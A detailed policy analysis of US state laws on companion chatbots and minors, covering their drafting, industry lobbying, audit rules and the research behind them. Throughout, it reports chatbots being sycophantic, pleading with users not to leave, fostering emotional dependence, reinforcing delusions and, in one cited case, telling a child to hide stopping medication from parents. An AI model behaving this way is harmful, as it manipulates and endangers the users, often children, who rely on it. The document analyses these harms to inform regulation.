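Colorado's draft goes further still on whether a company "designed" a service to simulate emotional companionship, a phrase that appears in two of the law's exemptions. One factor is whether training and deployment "prioritized, promoted, or failed to address sycophantic behavior". An operator could therefore be treated as having designed something it only neglected. The same reading would extend the three of Washington's eight examples that use the word "designed" to cover neglect, but Colorado's rules don't bind Washington's courts.

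The statutory phrase "simulates emotional dependence" could describe a chatbot that pretends to need the child or one that makes the child need it. The department's scenarios cover both, and one line of the draft has "stimulates" instead of "simulates".

Another provision would bar chatbots by default from retaining information from a minor's earlier sessions, which might reduce attachment more than any of the scenarios. Chatbots sustain relationships largely through memory, and a companion that forgets a child's name between sessions would probably be easier to leave. But the child could turn memory on, and the children most attached to the chatbot would have the most reason to do so.

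The rules were still in draft at the public hearing on 26 October. The department had issued a revised version on 6 October, and both the rules and the law were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Jordan Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between publication and enforcement. The department had said only that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this assurance isn't binding. If the attorney general keeps to it, intent will matter again in practice, and a company whose chatbot unintentionally encourages emotional dependence will face less risk of enforcement than the draft suggests.

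Parents, by contrast, considered "reasonable measures" too weak from the start and want legislators to strengthen the law next year, according to *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026).

### Do these laws overreach?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that state companion chatbot bills overreach. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) makes a similar case against HB 2225. Reason shares the aim of protecting minors but objects to the bill's vague definitions and requirements, and wants objective tests based on concrete product features.

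The complaint about vagueness is partly fair. A maths tutoring chatbot that congratulates a struggling student on every correct answer is using praise to keep the student working, and the law gives no way to tell when the praise becomes excessive. A cautious company might make its chatbot curt with every teenager, which would be a loss if feeling heard relieves loneliness.

It is much weaker against other items on the list. Anyone can say goodbye to a chatbot a few hundred times and count how often it pleads with them to stay, which is close to what De Freitas and colleagues did. An appeal for money to save a relationship is also easy to recognise, and it is hard to see what a child would lose if chatbots stopped making them. Colorado's draft suggests that a regulator can turn even a vague phrase into scenarios that a company can test before release. Washington's law does not direct any agency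 to write such rules, so its courts may have to do this case by case.

The Reason Foundation also worried that the bill would push companies towards verifying users' ages. The final law doesn't require this, and an operator that doesn't know a user's age has no duty under the list unless its chatbot is directed to minors. That protects privacy but, as in California, leaves out many children. Colorado requires operators to estimate users' ages, and NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned the state that courts have repeatedly blocked age-verification laws because they burden access to lawful speech.

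Pincus, in *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots)*, proposed applying the ban on manipulative techniques to everyone, so that operators would not need to know who is a child. The law would then also protect older people and adults with mental illness. Several researchers asked for the same change at that hearing, including Jared Moore, who led the Stanford study of therapy bots.

The experimental evidence comes from adults, so it fits this broader version better than the law that passed. The romance ban would be difficult to extend, because many adults knowingly choose a romantic companion, and a state that forbade it would override their choice and invite a First Amendment challenge. Legislators could avoid much of that by limiting the romance ban to minors and extending to adults only the rules on guilt, isolation and appeals for money.

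## Oregon's chatbot law and the bills that copied it: whose risk model is it?

Oregon's legislators passed a companion chatbot law in the same month as Washington's. Parts of it match bills from Nebraska, Idaho and other states almost word for word, and Google publicly supported several of those bills. Shared wording makes it harder to infer legislators' risk model from a law's text, because a copied sentence is mainly evidence of its original author's views.

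### What Oregon's law requires

A Senate committee on early childhood and behavioural health requested SB 1546, and a coalition of suicide prevention and mental health advocates promoted it, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1546 -1 Staff Measure Summary* lists adolescent brain development and referrals to behavioural health care among the issues members discussed. JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546* reports that the bill passed the Senate 26 to 1 and the House 52 to 0. The governor signed it on 31 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

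Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers systems designed to simulate a "platonic, intimate or romantic relationship" through the same three behaviours listed in New York's 2025 law. It exempts software used solely for purposes such as customer service, education or patient care.

Oregon goes furthest in its crisis protocol. New York and California require a referral to a crisis line. Oregon also requires operators to plan for users who keep talking about suicide after the referral, and to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what the chatbot does next. Legislators evidently assumed that a phone number often isn't enough. This assumption fits the Koko trial, in which few users in crisis expected to use their referrals.

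The law doesn't define this further intervention. *The Rest of the West*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, points to an earlier Virginia bill that was never enacted. It would have required operators to make reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police in some high-risk situations. An Oregon operator could probably comply with something milder, such as a supportive conversation that clinicians helped write.

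For minors, the law bans replies that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, as well as rewards or affirmations meant to maximise the time they spend chatting. Operators must also take reasonable measures against false statements about the chatbot's "identity, capabilities or training data". This requirement would cover a chatbot that says it is software but tells a 15-year-old that it learned from psychiatrists' case notes.

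Oregon legislators dropped parts of the public health approach before passing the law. An earlier version required operators to report their crisis referrals to the Oregon Health Authority, which would have published a summary. Legislators replaced this with a report that each operator posts on a public website, so no health agency has to collect the figures. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's first draft, *SB 1546*, also required an hourly break reminder for minors and a warning that companions might not suit them. The final law requires a reminder every three hours and doesn't require the warning.

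Individuals can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They must have lost money or property or suffered some "other injury in fact", which should be easier for a family to show than the injury to business or property that Washington requires.

### Where the shared sentences came from

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* identified six bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with a structure much like Oregon's. It reported that the bills had new exemptions and limits that favoured AI companies.

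The dates don't fit the idea that six states simply copied Oregon. Nebraska's committee heard its bill on 9 February, ten days before Oregon's Senate first passed SB 1546. The definitions also differ, since Idaho's and Nebraska's laws and Colorado's original bill use broad ones that don't depend on a relationship.

Idaho and Nebraska match Oregon most closely in a paragraph about minors. All three states require operators to take reasonable measures to prevent statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are talking to a human. They list the same four examples in the same order: claims to be human or sentient, simulated emotional dependence, romantic or sexual innuendo, and role-play of a romance between an adult and a minor.

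The list is odd because a chatbot can flirt without convincing anyone that it is human. Two drafters working separately are very unlikely to have made the same choice. The marked changes in Oregon's amended bill suggest that the paragraph was added late, so Oregon's legislators may have borrowed it too, either from another state's bill or from a source several states used.

Colorado's bill drew on more than one source. The version introduced in February had the broad definition from Nebraska and Idaho and a reporting duty much like California's. Its clause on false professional credentials matches, almost word for word, one in a model bill that consumer groups had published in January.

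### Three differences in wording

The table compares Oregon's law with Idaho's *Senate Bill No. 1297, As Amended* (2026), Nebraska's law as passed in April, and Colorado's bill as introduced.

| Version | A chatbot housed in a larger product | What the operator must know about a minor's age | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Exempt only in a video game, if it sticks to the game | "knows or has reason to believe" | Injured individuals |
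| Idaho | Exempt as "a feature within another software application" | "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" | Attorney general only |
| Nebraska | Exempt, in the same words | "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" | Attorney general only |
| Colorado, as introduced | Exempt, in the same words | "knows or has reasonable certainty" | Attorney general |

The exemption applies when the larger product is not itself a conversational AI service. It covers a chatbot in a word processor, and probably one that a teenager opens inside a social network. Transformer noted that Meta and Google could benefit. The same model in a standalone app would have to comply, even if it behaved identically. Oregon's law exempts embedded chatbots only in video games, and only if their conversations are limited to the game. But it may not cover a general-purpose assistant at all, because the company didn't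 design it to simulate a relationship.

The second difference matters when a user who never gave an age mentions eighth-grade homework and an early bedtime. Under Oregon's law, the operator arguably has reason to believe the user is a child. Under Idaho's, it could reply that adults also make things up and that it wasn't reasonably certain. Idaho's and Nebraska's duties towards minors also apply mostly to account holders, which leaves out a child who uses a chatbot without registering. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, called such provisions a "technical loophole". The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that even Hawaii's version, which then had the same wording as Idaho's, could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data.

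Idaho and Nebraska both cap civil penalties at $500,000 per operator. The penalty is $1,000 per violation, so an operator reaches the cap after 500 violations, which the operator of a popular chatbot could commit in an afternoon. Actual damages can exceed the cap, but the attorney general would have to seek them.

*Chatbot bills passed by US states diverge along political lines* (Miller, 2026) found that Republican-led states were relying on attorneys general for enforcement while Democrats were turning to private lawsuits. If so, the choice may depend more on a party's view of lawsuits than on its view of chatbots. There are exceptions to this split. New York's 2025 law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, and Oregon's House Republicans cast no votes against private suits.

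Arizona's bill applied its duties towards minors only to "an account holder who is a minor". Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it in June. In October the state's attorney general sued OpenAI on a much broader theory of harm than any of these bills contain, so the veto alone is poor evidence that Arizona's officials thought the danger was small.

Hawaii's bill started with the same exemption as Nebraska's, but the state's final law uses a definition close to Oregon's.

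Georgia's SB 540 was the only one of the six bills without the exemption for embedded chatbots, probably because its definition made the exemption unnecessary. Like Oregon's law, it covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship, which already excludes a writing aid in a word processor. Nebraska's definition is broad enough to need some way to leave out trivial features. Georgia's legislators also added duties of their own. According to FPF, operators must check ages, with methods matched to the risk, before giving access to chatbots that may produce sexually explicit material, and they must offer parents tools to manage a child's privacy and safety settings. These additions, along with the rule against chatbots that refute their own disclosure, are better evidence of what Georgia's legislators worried about than anything the six bills have in common.

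### Google's part

The clearest record of Google's involvement comes from Nebraska. The transcript in the Nebraska Legislature's *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee February 9, 2026* (2026) begins with the sponsor, Senator Eliot Bostar, describing children who mistake a chatbot for a person, see inappropriate content, or come to rely emotionally on a system "not designed to act in their best interests". Another senator, who had just received a letter from TechNet, asked whether that trade group had brought Bostar the bill. Bostar said the bill began with his own interest in the subject, after some "troubling events", and that he then worked with industry to find the right statutory language. He handed out an amendment that day that reflected this work.

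Google's representative, Tim Hruza, spoke next and supported the bill. Reading from a letter by a Google colleague, he named the Gemini apps among the products at issue and said the bill would set a "consistent responsibility floor across the industry". He also said that Google already refers users in crisis to hotlines. In this account, the risk comes from companies that haven't adopted the safeguards Google already has, and a law fixes it by making them catch up. This account is convenient for Google, which would have to change little. The committee asked Hruza only one question, which was whether the conversations with Bostar had been "real or AI".

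Two business groups also testified in favour, and nobody opposed the bill. Both groups praised the absence of a private right of action. Google had its own reason to care about this, because a month earlier it had agreed to settle Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. The only clinician to testify, the psychologist Mary Pipher, hadn't planned to speak on the bill. She warned that children who use chatbots as therapists may think they are getting help when they aren't.

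The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists the committee's changes. Members exempted customer service chatbots, as one of the business groups had asked, and made enforcement by the attorney general optional instead of mandatory. They advanced the bill 8 to 0. The text became law in April as part of LB 525, a farm data privacy bill, so the final vote covered both the chatbot rules and rules on who may sell information about crop yields and cattle.

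Transformer found that Google had also supported the bills in Hawaii and Arizona, and that a Google representative had proposed changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors responded to Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's role in writing them. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress had not seen any model bill but said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on particular provisions. McQue's September report for NPR described Google as drafting chatbot laws around the country.

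Bostar's stated concern may still be sincere. A legislator with few staff who wants to protect children may well accept a draft from people who know the technology. But the exemptions can come from someone else, and the vote doesn't distinguish them from Bostar's own concern.

### Rival texts

Advocacy groups, like companies, write bills for legislators. In *People-First Chatbot Bill*, Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) offer model legislation from the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. They treat a chatbot as a product, comparing a harmful one to a charger that starts a fire. Their bill covers users of all ages, nearly every chatbot, and the companies that create or distribute them.

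The central clause makes a company liable for any injury it causes a user through the chatbot, even if it "exercised all reasonable care". This goes further than ordinary product liability, which generally requires a defect. It also removes the need to decide whether a harmful reply came from greed, carelessness or an accident of training. The difficulty then is proving causation, since a chatbot's part in a year of worsening depression is harder to establish than a charger's part in a fire.

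The model bill would also limit how companies use conversations and personal data, partly to make manipulative companion features harder to build. Users could sue for $5,000 per violation of these privacy rules. Companies would have to assess the risks to users every month, against measures the attorney general sets. The bill has no specific crisis protocol.

Winters and colleagues list dozens of endorsing groups, including the Young People's Alliance. Its director, Sam Hiner, told Transformer that the six bills would end up "cementing the status quo". He may be right, but he was also promoting competing wording, having advocated an alternative in Hawaii.

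In California, OpenAI and Common Sense Media tried to bypass the legislature. Each proposed its own ballot measure on children and AI, and in January 2026 they agreed on a joint one with age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits. They later halted it. Because the joint measure was a compromise between a company and one of its critics, it probably doesn't fully reflect either side's view of the danger.

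### Sponsors' statements and late amendments

Colorado's record makes it easier to tell what legislators believed from what they copied, because members kept rewriting the bill. Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor, said in the Colorado House Democrats' *AI Chatbot Protections Bill Passes Committee* (2026) that chatbots had "encouraged suicides and engaged in romantic interactions with minors". His later amendment is stronger evidence of his beliefs than this statement. The original bill exempted all voice-activated assistants. Camacho's amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2026), limited the exemption to assistants that can't produce sexually explicit content or keep up a dialogue about suicide or self-harm.

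In the Senate, Kyle Mullica wanted chatbots to shut down sexual conversations with children, while the bill had only required companies to try to prevent explicit content. The Miami Herald reported that his amendment, which passed, would also apply if the chatbot produced such content without a direct prompt from the user. Mullica therefore had in mind a chatbot that starts the harm itself, a possibility the borrowed text doesn't spell out. (The official summary of the final act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), mentions only cases where the user raises the subject.) Mullica invoked the death of Juliana Peralta, but her mother, Cynthia Montoya, who lives in his district, fought the bill.

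Amendments like these are good evidence of how legislators think about risk, because someone had to notice a gap in the draft, decide that it mattered and persuade colleagues to close it. But lobbyists can write amendments too, as Nebraska's customer service exemption suggests, so an amendment that makes a law stricter over industry's objections is better evidence than one that industry requested. Definitions that three states share word for word and lists of exemptions that nobody debated are much weaker evidence.

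### Do the exemptions mean that only companion apps are dangerous?

The exemption for embedded chatbots is weak evidence that legislators saw a danger only in specialised companion apps and trusted the assistants inside familiar products. Idaho's and Nebraska's laws, which have the exemption, also cover stand-alone general assistants, as Google acknowledged by naming Gemini. Oregon's and Georgia's laws come closer to singling out companion apps, and neither has such a broad exemption.

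Idaho's own amendment also fits badly with the inference. Senator Ben Toews, the sponsor, moved the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Amendment to S.B. No. 1297* (2026), which exempts a video game's chatbot only if it stays on the subject of the game and doesn't discuss matters such as mental health or self-harm. But the preceding clause already exempts any feature inside another program, with no such condition. A game's chatbot that talks about suicide may therefore still be exempt under the older clause, though a court might let the specific rule override the general one. Toews evidently thought that an embedded chatbot could be dangerous, and the borrowed exemption doesn't reflect that.

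Colorado's legislators dealt with the problem directly. The broad exemption was apparently gone by the time the bill left the House. The Senate sponsors then offered a narrower one in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026), and the committee adopted it without objection. This exemption does not cover features designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence, or any feature of a social media platform. The final act's duty to estimate ages also covers users without an account, which makes it harder for a company to avoid its other duties by not asking users' ages.

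A chatbot inside a social network is probably exempt in Nebraska, but it is not exempt in Colorado under the Senate committee's wording. Nebraska's senators probably wanted to exempt harmless features in other software, and nobody at the hearing asked what else the clause would exempt. They are unlikely to believe that a social network makes a chatbot safer for children.

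## California's AB 1064 and Adam's Law: from banning capable chatbots to auditing them

California's legislators passed two bills on companion chatbots in 2025. The milder one, SB 243, required reminders and a crisis protocol. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering minors any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill, lists among these harms sexually explicit interactions with a child and encouraging a child towards self-harm, suicidal thoughts or violence.

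Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on the same day, after weeks of lobbying, according to Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots*. He worried that AB 1064 could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. In his veto message, which appears in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he agreed with the legislature about the harm, calling the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent," but argued that the state can't prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them away from it.

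In 2026, Connecticut's legislators enacted a similar standard in SB 5, which takes effect in 2027. Connecticut's definition of a chatbot appears broad, so the standard could apply to general assistants as well as companion apps.

### Why "foreseeably capable" is a demanding test

A foreseeable-capability standard requires a company to offer a chatbot that could not foreseeably do the listed things. The company can't defend itself by showing that it took precautions. This standard is difficult to meet because chatbots generate replies probabilistically, so tuning and filters can make harmful replies rarer but not impossible.

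Harmful replies can also be rare and still occur every day if enough people use a chatbot. The committee's staff cite a report that roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots and 11 percent use them daily. If teenagers send one chatbot ten million messages a day, and one reply in a million encourages self-harm, the chatbot will produce about ten such replies a day. A company that has measured the rate can foresee them.

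A company also cannot prove by testing that the failure rate is zero. If it runs *n* independent test conversations without a failure, it can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 30,000 clean conversations, one in 10,000 could still go wrong. This bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and few companies will have tested anything like a teenager's months-long role-play with a fictional boyfriend.

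A court might have read the standard more leniently, to cover only harms likely enough to matter in ordinary use. Supporters could also reply that a company unable to stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide shouldn't offer it to 12-year-olds. About two weeks after the veto, Character.AI announced it would bar users under 18, so at least one large company chose on its own the outcome Newsom feared.

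### What Adam's Law requires

Bauer-Kahan then joined Senator Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks in writing a successor, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It grew partly out of the ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had halted. *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release, describes the legislation as the most comprehensive of its kind in the country. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

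LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records that the Assembly amended the bill on 17 and 28 August, after the committee's July analysis. Comparing the June version with Adam's Law as enacted shows that the changes were large.

| Subject | Version of 25 June | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Risks the operator must reduce | Any child safety risk | Those it identified in its own risk assessment |
| Memory | Operator deletes conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agrees otherwise | Off by default, with looser rules from age 16 |
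| Alerts to a linked parent | Within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk of any covered harm | Only for a credible, imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and the operator may offer a direct link to a crisis line instead |
| Independent audits | Every year | Every two years, starting by 2029 for large companies |
| Attorney general's public report on audits | Every year | None |
| Punitive damages | Yes | No |

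From 1 July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must summarise any test results for four kinds of harm: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child", highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify that choice. This rule makes sense if a company can tune a chatbot to score well on a published test without making it safer.

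The operator must then "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found. Suppose tests show that a new version encourages simulated 14-year-olds to rely on it for emotional support in 2 percent of conversations. The operator might retrain it, reduce the figure to 0.1 percent, document the work and release it. Under AB 1064, a similar remaining failure rate for one of the bill's listed harms could have barred the operator from offering the chatbot to children. Adam's Law treats harm as a rate that operators should measure and reduce, but it doesn't specify what rate is low enough.

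The bill's 17 August text was closer to AB 1064. It required operators to ensure that a chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of covered harm to a minor (CalMatters, 2026). This would have made operators answerable for the product as well as their procedures, while still tolerating some risk. Legislators deleted this duty on 28 August. They also limited mitigation to risks identified in the assessment, so a careless company has less to fix than a thorough one.

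Other duties apply whatever the assessment finds. By default, the operator must limit a child to an hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off notifications and memory. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. For users aged 16 and 17, an operator that provides memory by default must guard against the "degradation" of its safety measures, for example by limiting long conversations. This clause implies that the problem is the system, because its safeguards weaken as a conversation grows, whereas a reminder to take a break implies that the problem is the child's habits.

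The law also lists fourteen things that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. Several resemble items on Washington's list, but all fourteen apply whether or not the output was "designed" to have its effect. An operator must try to stop its chatbot from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest in the child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The 17 August version named ways of doing this, with "model training" first. The enacted law leaves the method to the operator, who may prefer to add a sentence to the chatbot's hidden instructions because that is cheaper than training.

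Penalties run up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Legislators therefore expected some violations to be unintentional and considered those less serious. A child can also sue for actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress".

Adam's Law fixes one weakness of SB 243, whose duties towards minors applied only when the operator knew the user's age. Operators must either determine users' ages, mainly from a signal that parents can set up on a child's device, or give every user the child protections. But the law also repeals SB 243's three-hour reminder and its rule on sexual content for minors. The repeal has no delayed start, so it appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the new protections. If so, California will have fewer chatbot rules for children in the first half of 2027 than it has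 now.

### What an auditor would see

SB 243 had lost its audit requirement, which TechNet told the committee happened "following industry engagement". Adam's Law restores limited audits. An outside auditor examines the company's "internal controls, processes, and systems" and reports whether it has adopted and followed policies for complying with the law. The auditor must also describe the tests the company ran to see whether its safeguards work, but doesn't have to test the chatbot. A company with well-documented policies might therefore do well in the audit even if its chatbot is manipulative, unless its own tests reveal the problem.

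Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which probably leaves out most specialised companion apps. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit, while the attorney general gets a fuller summary and can request the report itself for cause.

The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, became law. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. The shorter version should therefore apply. It omits the detailed rules on auditors' independence, presumably because the registry's standards will cover it.

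Audits and risk assessments can miss failures that nobody thought to test for. Incident reports can catch some of these. Operators must let outsiders report risks to children, and the attorney general must set up a similar channel for consumers by 2028. A parent who reads a disturbing conversation could then alert the company to a fault that scripted tests had missed.

### How sycophancy arises

In their July analysis, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection are unusually explicit about why chatbots behave badly. They explain that sycophancy emerges when developers tune a model on human feedback, and that companies have a reason to tolerate it because it makes people want to use the chatbot more.

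The first step can begin with a small preference. Suppose a user describes an argument with a friend, and raters compare two answers. One takes the user's side, and the other suggests that the friend had reason to be upset. If raters choose the agreeable answer 55 times out of 100, the model that predicts ratings scores it about 0.2 higher under the usual method (the natural logarithm of 55/45).

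The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard theory, this multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the odds rise by about a fifth. If β is 0.05, they rise about 55-fold, so a chatbot that took the user's side half the time now does so 98 percent of the time. This happens even though the raters only slightly preferred agreement and nobody wanted a flatterer.

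After release, users trust the agreeable chatbot and come back, and the company sees rising use. If the company also tunes the next version on these users' ratings, it may strengthen the chatbot's habit of agreeing. A company that discovers the problem at this stage can fix it only by removing something its customers like.

Others in the same record describe the cause of sycophancy differently. The staff quote a paper by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths in which models "inadvertently" favour information that supports the user's story. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, called sycophancy "a curated design choice". Padilla described companion chatbots as "designed to capture young people's attention". These accounts can all be partly true, since sycophancy may arise by accident and companies may keep it because it is profitable.

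It is hard to know how many legislators held the staff's view. *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April analysis of a parallel bill, contains nearly the same passage, so members of that committee had at least two chances to read it. That doesn't show that they read it or that it changed any votes.

### What agreement does to people

The staff rely mainly on *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Cheng and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026. They compared AI answers with crowdsourced human ones. According to the staff's summary, the AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often on average. That figure is relative, so if the humans had validated the behaviour in 40 of every 100 cases, the AI would have done so in about 60.

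The study also found that after a single interaction with a sycophantic AI, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, and more convinced that they had been right. They trusted sycophantic AI more and wanted to use it more.

The study supports two steps in the staff's argument, that chatbots agree too readily and that people like it. It is weaker evidence of lasting harm, because an intention formed after one conversation may fade by the next morning. It also can't show how companies respond to the incentive. But its findings may help explain why warning labels did so little in the later experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues.

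The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) mentions reports that GPT-4o, after an April 2025 update that OpenAI later withdrew, had endorsed a user's decision to stop taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI partly blamed training on users' ratings, which fits the first half of the staff's account well. The second half fits less well, because OpenAI withdrew the update instead of keeping a fault that might have increased use, though public embarrassment probably contributed to that decision. A company could more easily tolerate a milder tendency to agree with users, because it wouldn't lead people to post screenshots.

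### Do chatbots cause delusions?

The most serious harm that staff connect with sycophancy is delusion. They cite a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report in which psychiatrists described dozens of recent patients who had developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots. Some believed they had made a scientific breakthrough or were talking to the dead. One San Francisco psychiatrist had treated 15 such patients. OpenAI's data suggested that about 560,000 of its weekly users might show signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania.

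*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány et al., 2025) proposes a feedback loop in which a vulnerable user states an odd belief, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a stronger version. The chatbot adapts to what the user has told it, so its next reply supports the belief more strongly too. Dohnány and colleagues call this an "echo chamber of one" and worry that personalisation will make it worse.

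Even a careful reasoner can go wrong if a chatbot selects the evidence. Suppose a man thinks there is an even chance that he has discovered a new law of physics. He asks a chatbot about it and gets five facts that fit his theory, each of which he considers twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. He correctly calculates that his odds have risen from even to 32 to 1, or 97 percent. But the chatbot chose those facts because they fit, and it could have found five for a false theory too, so he was wrong to treat them as a fair sample.

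It is unclear how often this makes people ill. No formal diagnosis exists, and the experts in the *Journal*'s report stopped short of saying that chatbots cause psychosis. Some people among hundreds of millions of users would have psychotic or manic symptoms anyway, so OpenAI's figure means little without a comparison group. Someone may also talk to a chatbot all night because a manic episode is already beginning. Moore and colleagues' finding that models sometimes encourage delusional thinking supports the idea that chatbots contribute to the loop, but it doesn't show how many people become ill who otherwise wouldn't have.

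Adam's Law only indirectly addresses the loop in which a chatbot reinforces a user's delusion. With memory off, a chatbot can't build on what a child said last week, but a belief can still grow within an hour-long session. The law's list of fourteen behaviours doesn't include reinforcing a delusion. Adults get no new protection unless the operator applies the child rules to everyone.

### A definition of sycophancy that didn't survive

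Until 17 August the bill prohibited "excessively sycophantic" responses to children. It defined a response as sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", and as excessively so if it was also likely to do substantial damage to the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice".

The words "or effect" fit the staff's theory because they covered a habit that training produced by accident. But other parts of the definition had gaps. It covered preferences and desires but not beliefs, so it didn't clearly apply to a chatbot that endorses a delusion. It never referred to truth. The reference to engagement could also exclude a chatbot that approves a terrible plan in one sentence, if the user then logs off satisfied.

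The test for excess came from the definition of a "dark pattern" in California's privacy law. An interface that hides the button for cancelling a subscription is a dark pattern because it can stop people from doing what they want. A sycophantic chatbot usually encourages people to do what they already wanted, so it is harder to argue that it has impaired their choice. The definition might therefore have missed much of the behaviour that Cheng and colleagues measured.

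A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the word "sycophantic" pejorative and the definition subjective, and asked for a ban on specific conduct instead. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, thought the ban too vague to comply with and possibly unconstitutional. Committee staff suggested that the bill's author clarify the term. Legislators then removed both definitions and added requirements, including measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

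The new rule is easier to apply because nobody has to prove an effect on engagement or autonomy. But like Washington's rule on praise, the enacted law leaves out agreement, which was central to the staff's explanation. A chatbot probably complies if it calmly assures a 15-year-old who read a friend's private messages that anyone would have done the same. Legislators had just heard that a ban based on the staff's explanation would be hard to enforce, so the omission doesn't show that they rejected the explanation.

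### What 42 attorneys general asked for

In a December 2025 letter to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and other AI companies, the attorneys general of 42 states and territories had already gone further than any of these bills. They called "sycophantic and delusional outputs" dark patterns and listed complaints from parents, including one about a chatbot that told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from their parents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the letter at length.

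Several of the letter's sixteen requests concern how companies build models. The attorneys general wanted companies to train the people who rate answers to deal with sycophancy, which starts with those ratings, according to the staff's account. They asked for safety tests before release and procedures to recall a model if a company can't stop its dangerous outputs. They also wanted companies that find dangerous outputs to publish what they changed in the training data and tuning. Finally, they asked companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety" and to tie executives' performance reviews to safety.

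These requests imply that a fault can arise in training, that tests can reveal it, and that managers who depend on growth may leave it unfixed. The last point concerns how companies make decisions, which better filters and more reminders wouldn't change. Adam's Law includes risk assessments, audits and incident reports, but not recalls or a separation of safety from revenue. The letter was also easier to write than a law, which has to define sycophancy precisely, win votes and be defended in court.

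### Industry's objections

TechNet complained that California was adding a second framework before anyone knew whether SB 243 worked. That objection is fair, since the law's first annual reports aren't due until July 2027. But waiting would also have had a downside, because those reports will mostly count crisis referrals and include little about sycophancy or dependence. Legislators responded to TechNet's complaint about conflicting duties by repealing the overlapping parts of SB 243.

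TechNet also objected to fixed time limits. The law uses SB 243's broad definition of a companion chatbot, so the two-hour cap could apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. A parent can lift the cap, but it remains for teenagers whose parents never link an account. The cap treats an hour of algebra and an hour of simulated romance alike, though they are unlikely to carry the same risk. But a timer doesn't require anyone to detect how a teenager is using the chatbot.

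The coalition doubted that companies could predict severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child", because children differ so much. Legislators kept the phrase, which may favour companies, since a chatbot that harms only unusually susceptible children could pass a test based on a typical child.

Startups objected to the cost of audits, pointing to Europe, where they said a few auditors charge high fees and each audit begins as the last one ends. Legislators responded with the two-year cycle and the revenue threshold. They also dropped punitive damages, which the coalition had called excessive because prosecutors could have sought them without proving harm.

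The courts may be a bigger obstacle. According to an analysis by the Assembly's judiciary staff, which CalMatters reproduces, courts blocked an earlier California law on children's online services because they found that requiring companies to estimate ages and assess risks burdened protected speech. Adam's Law also requires risk assessments, although operators can avoid checking ages if they give every user the protections required for children.

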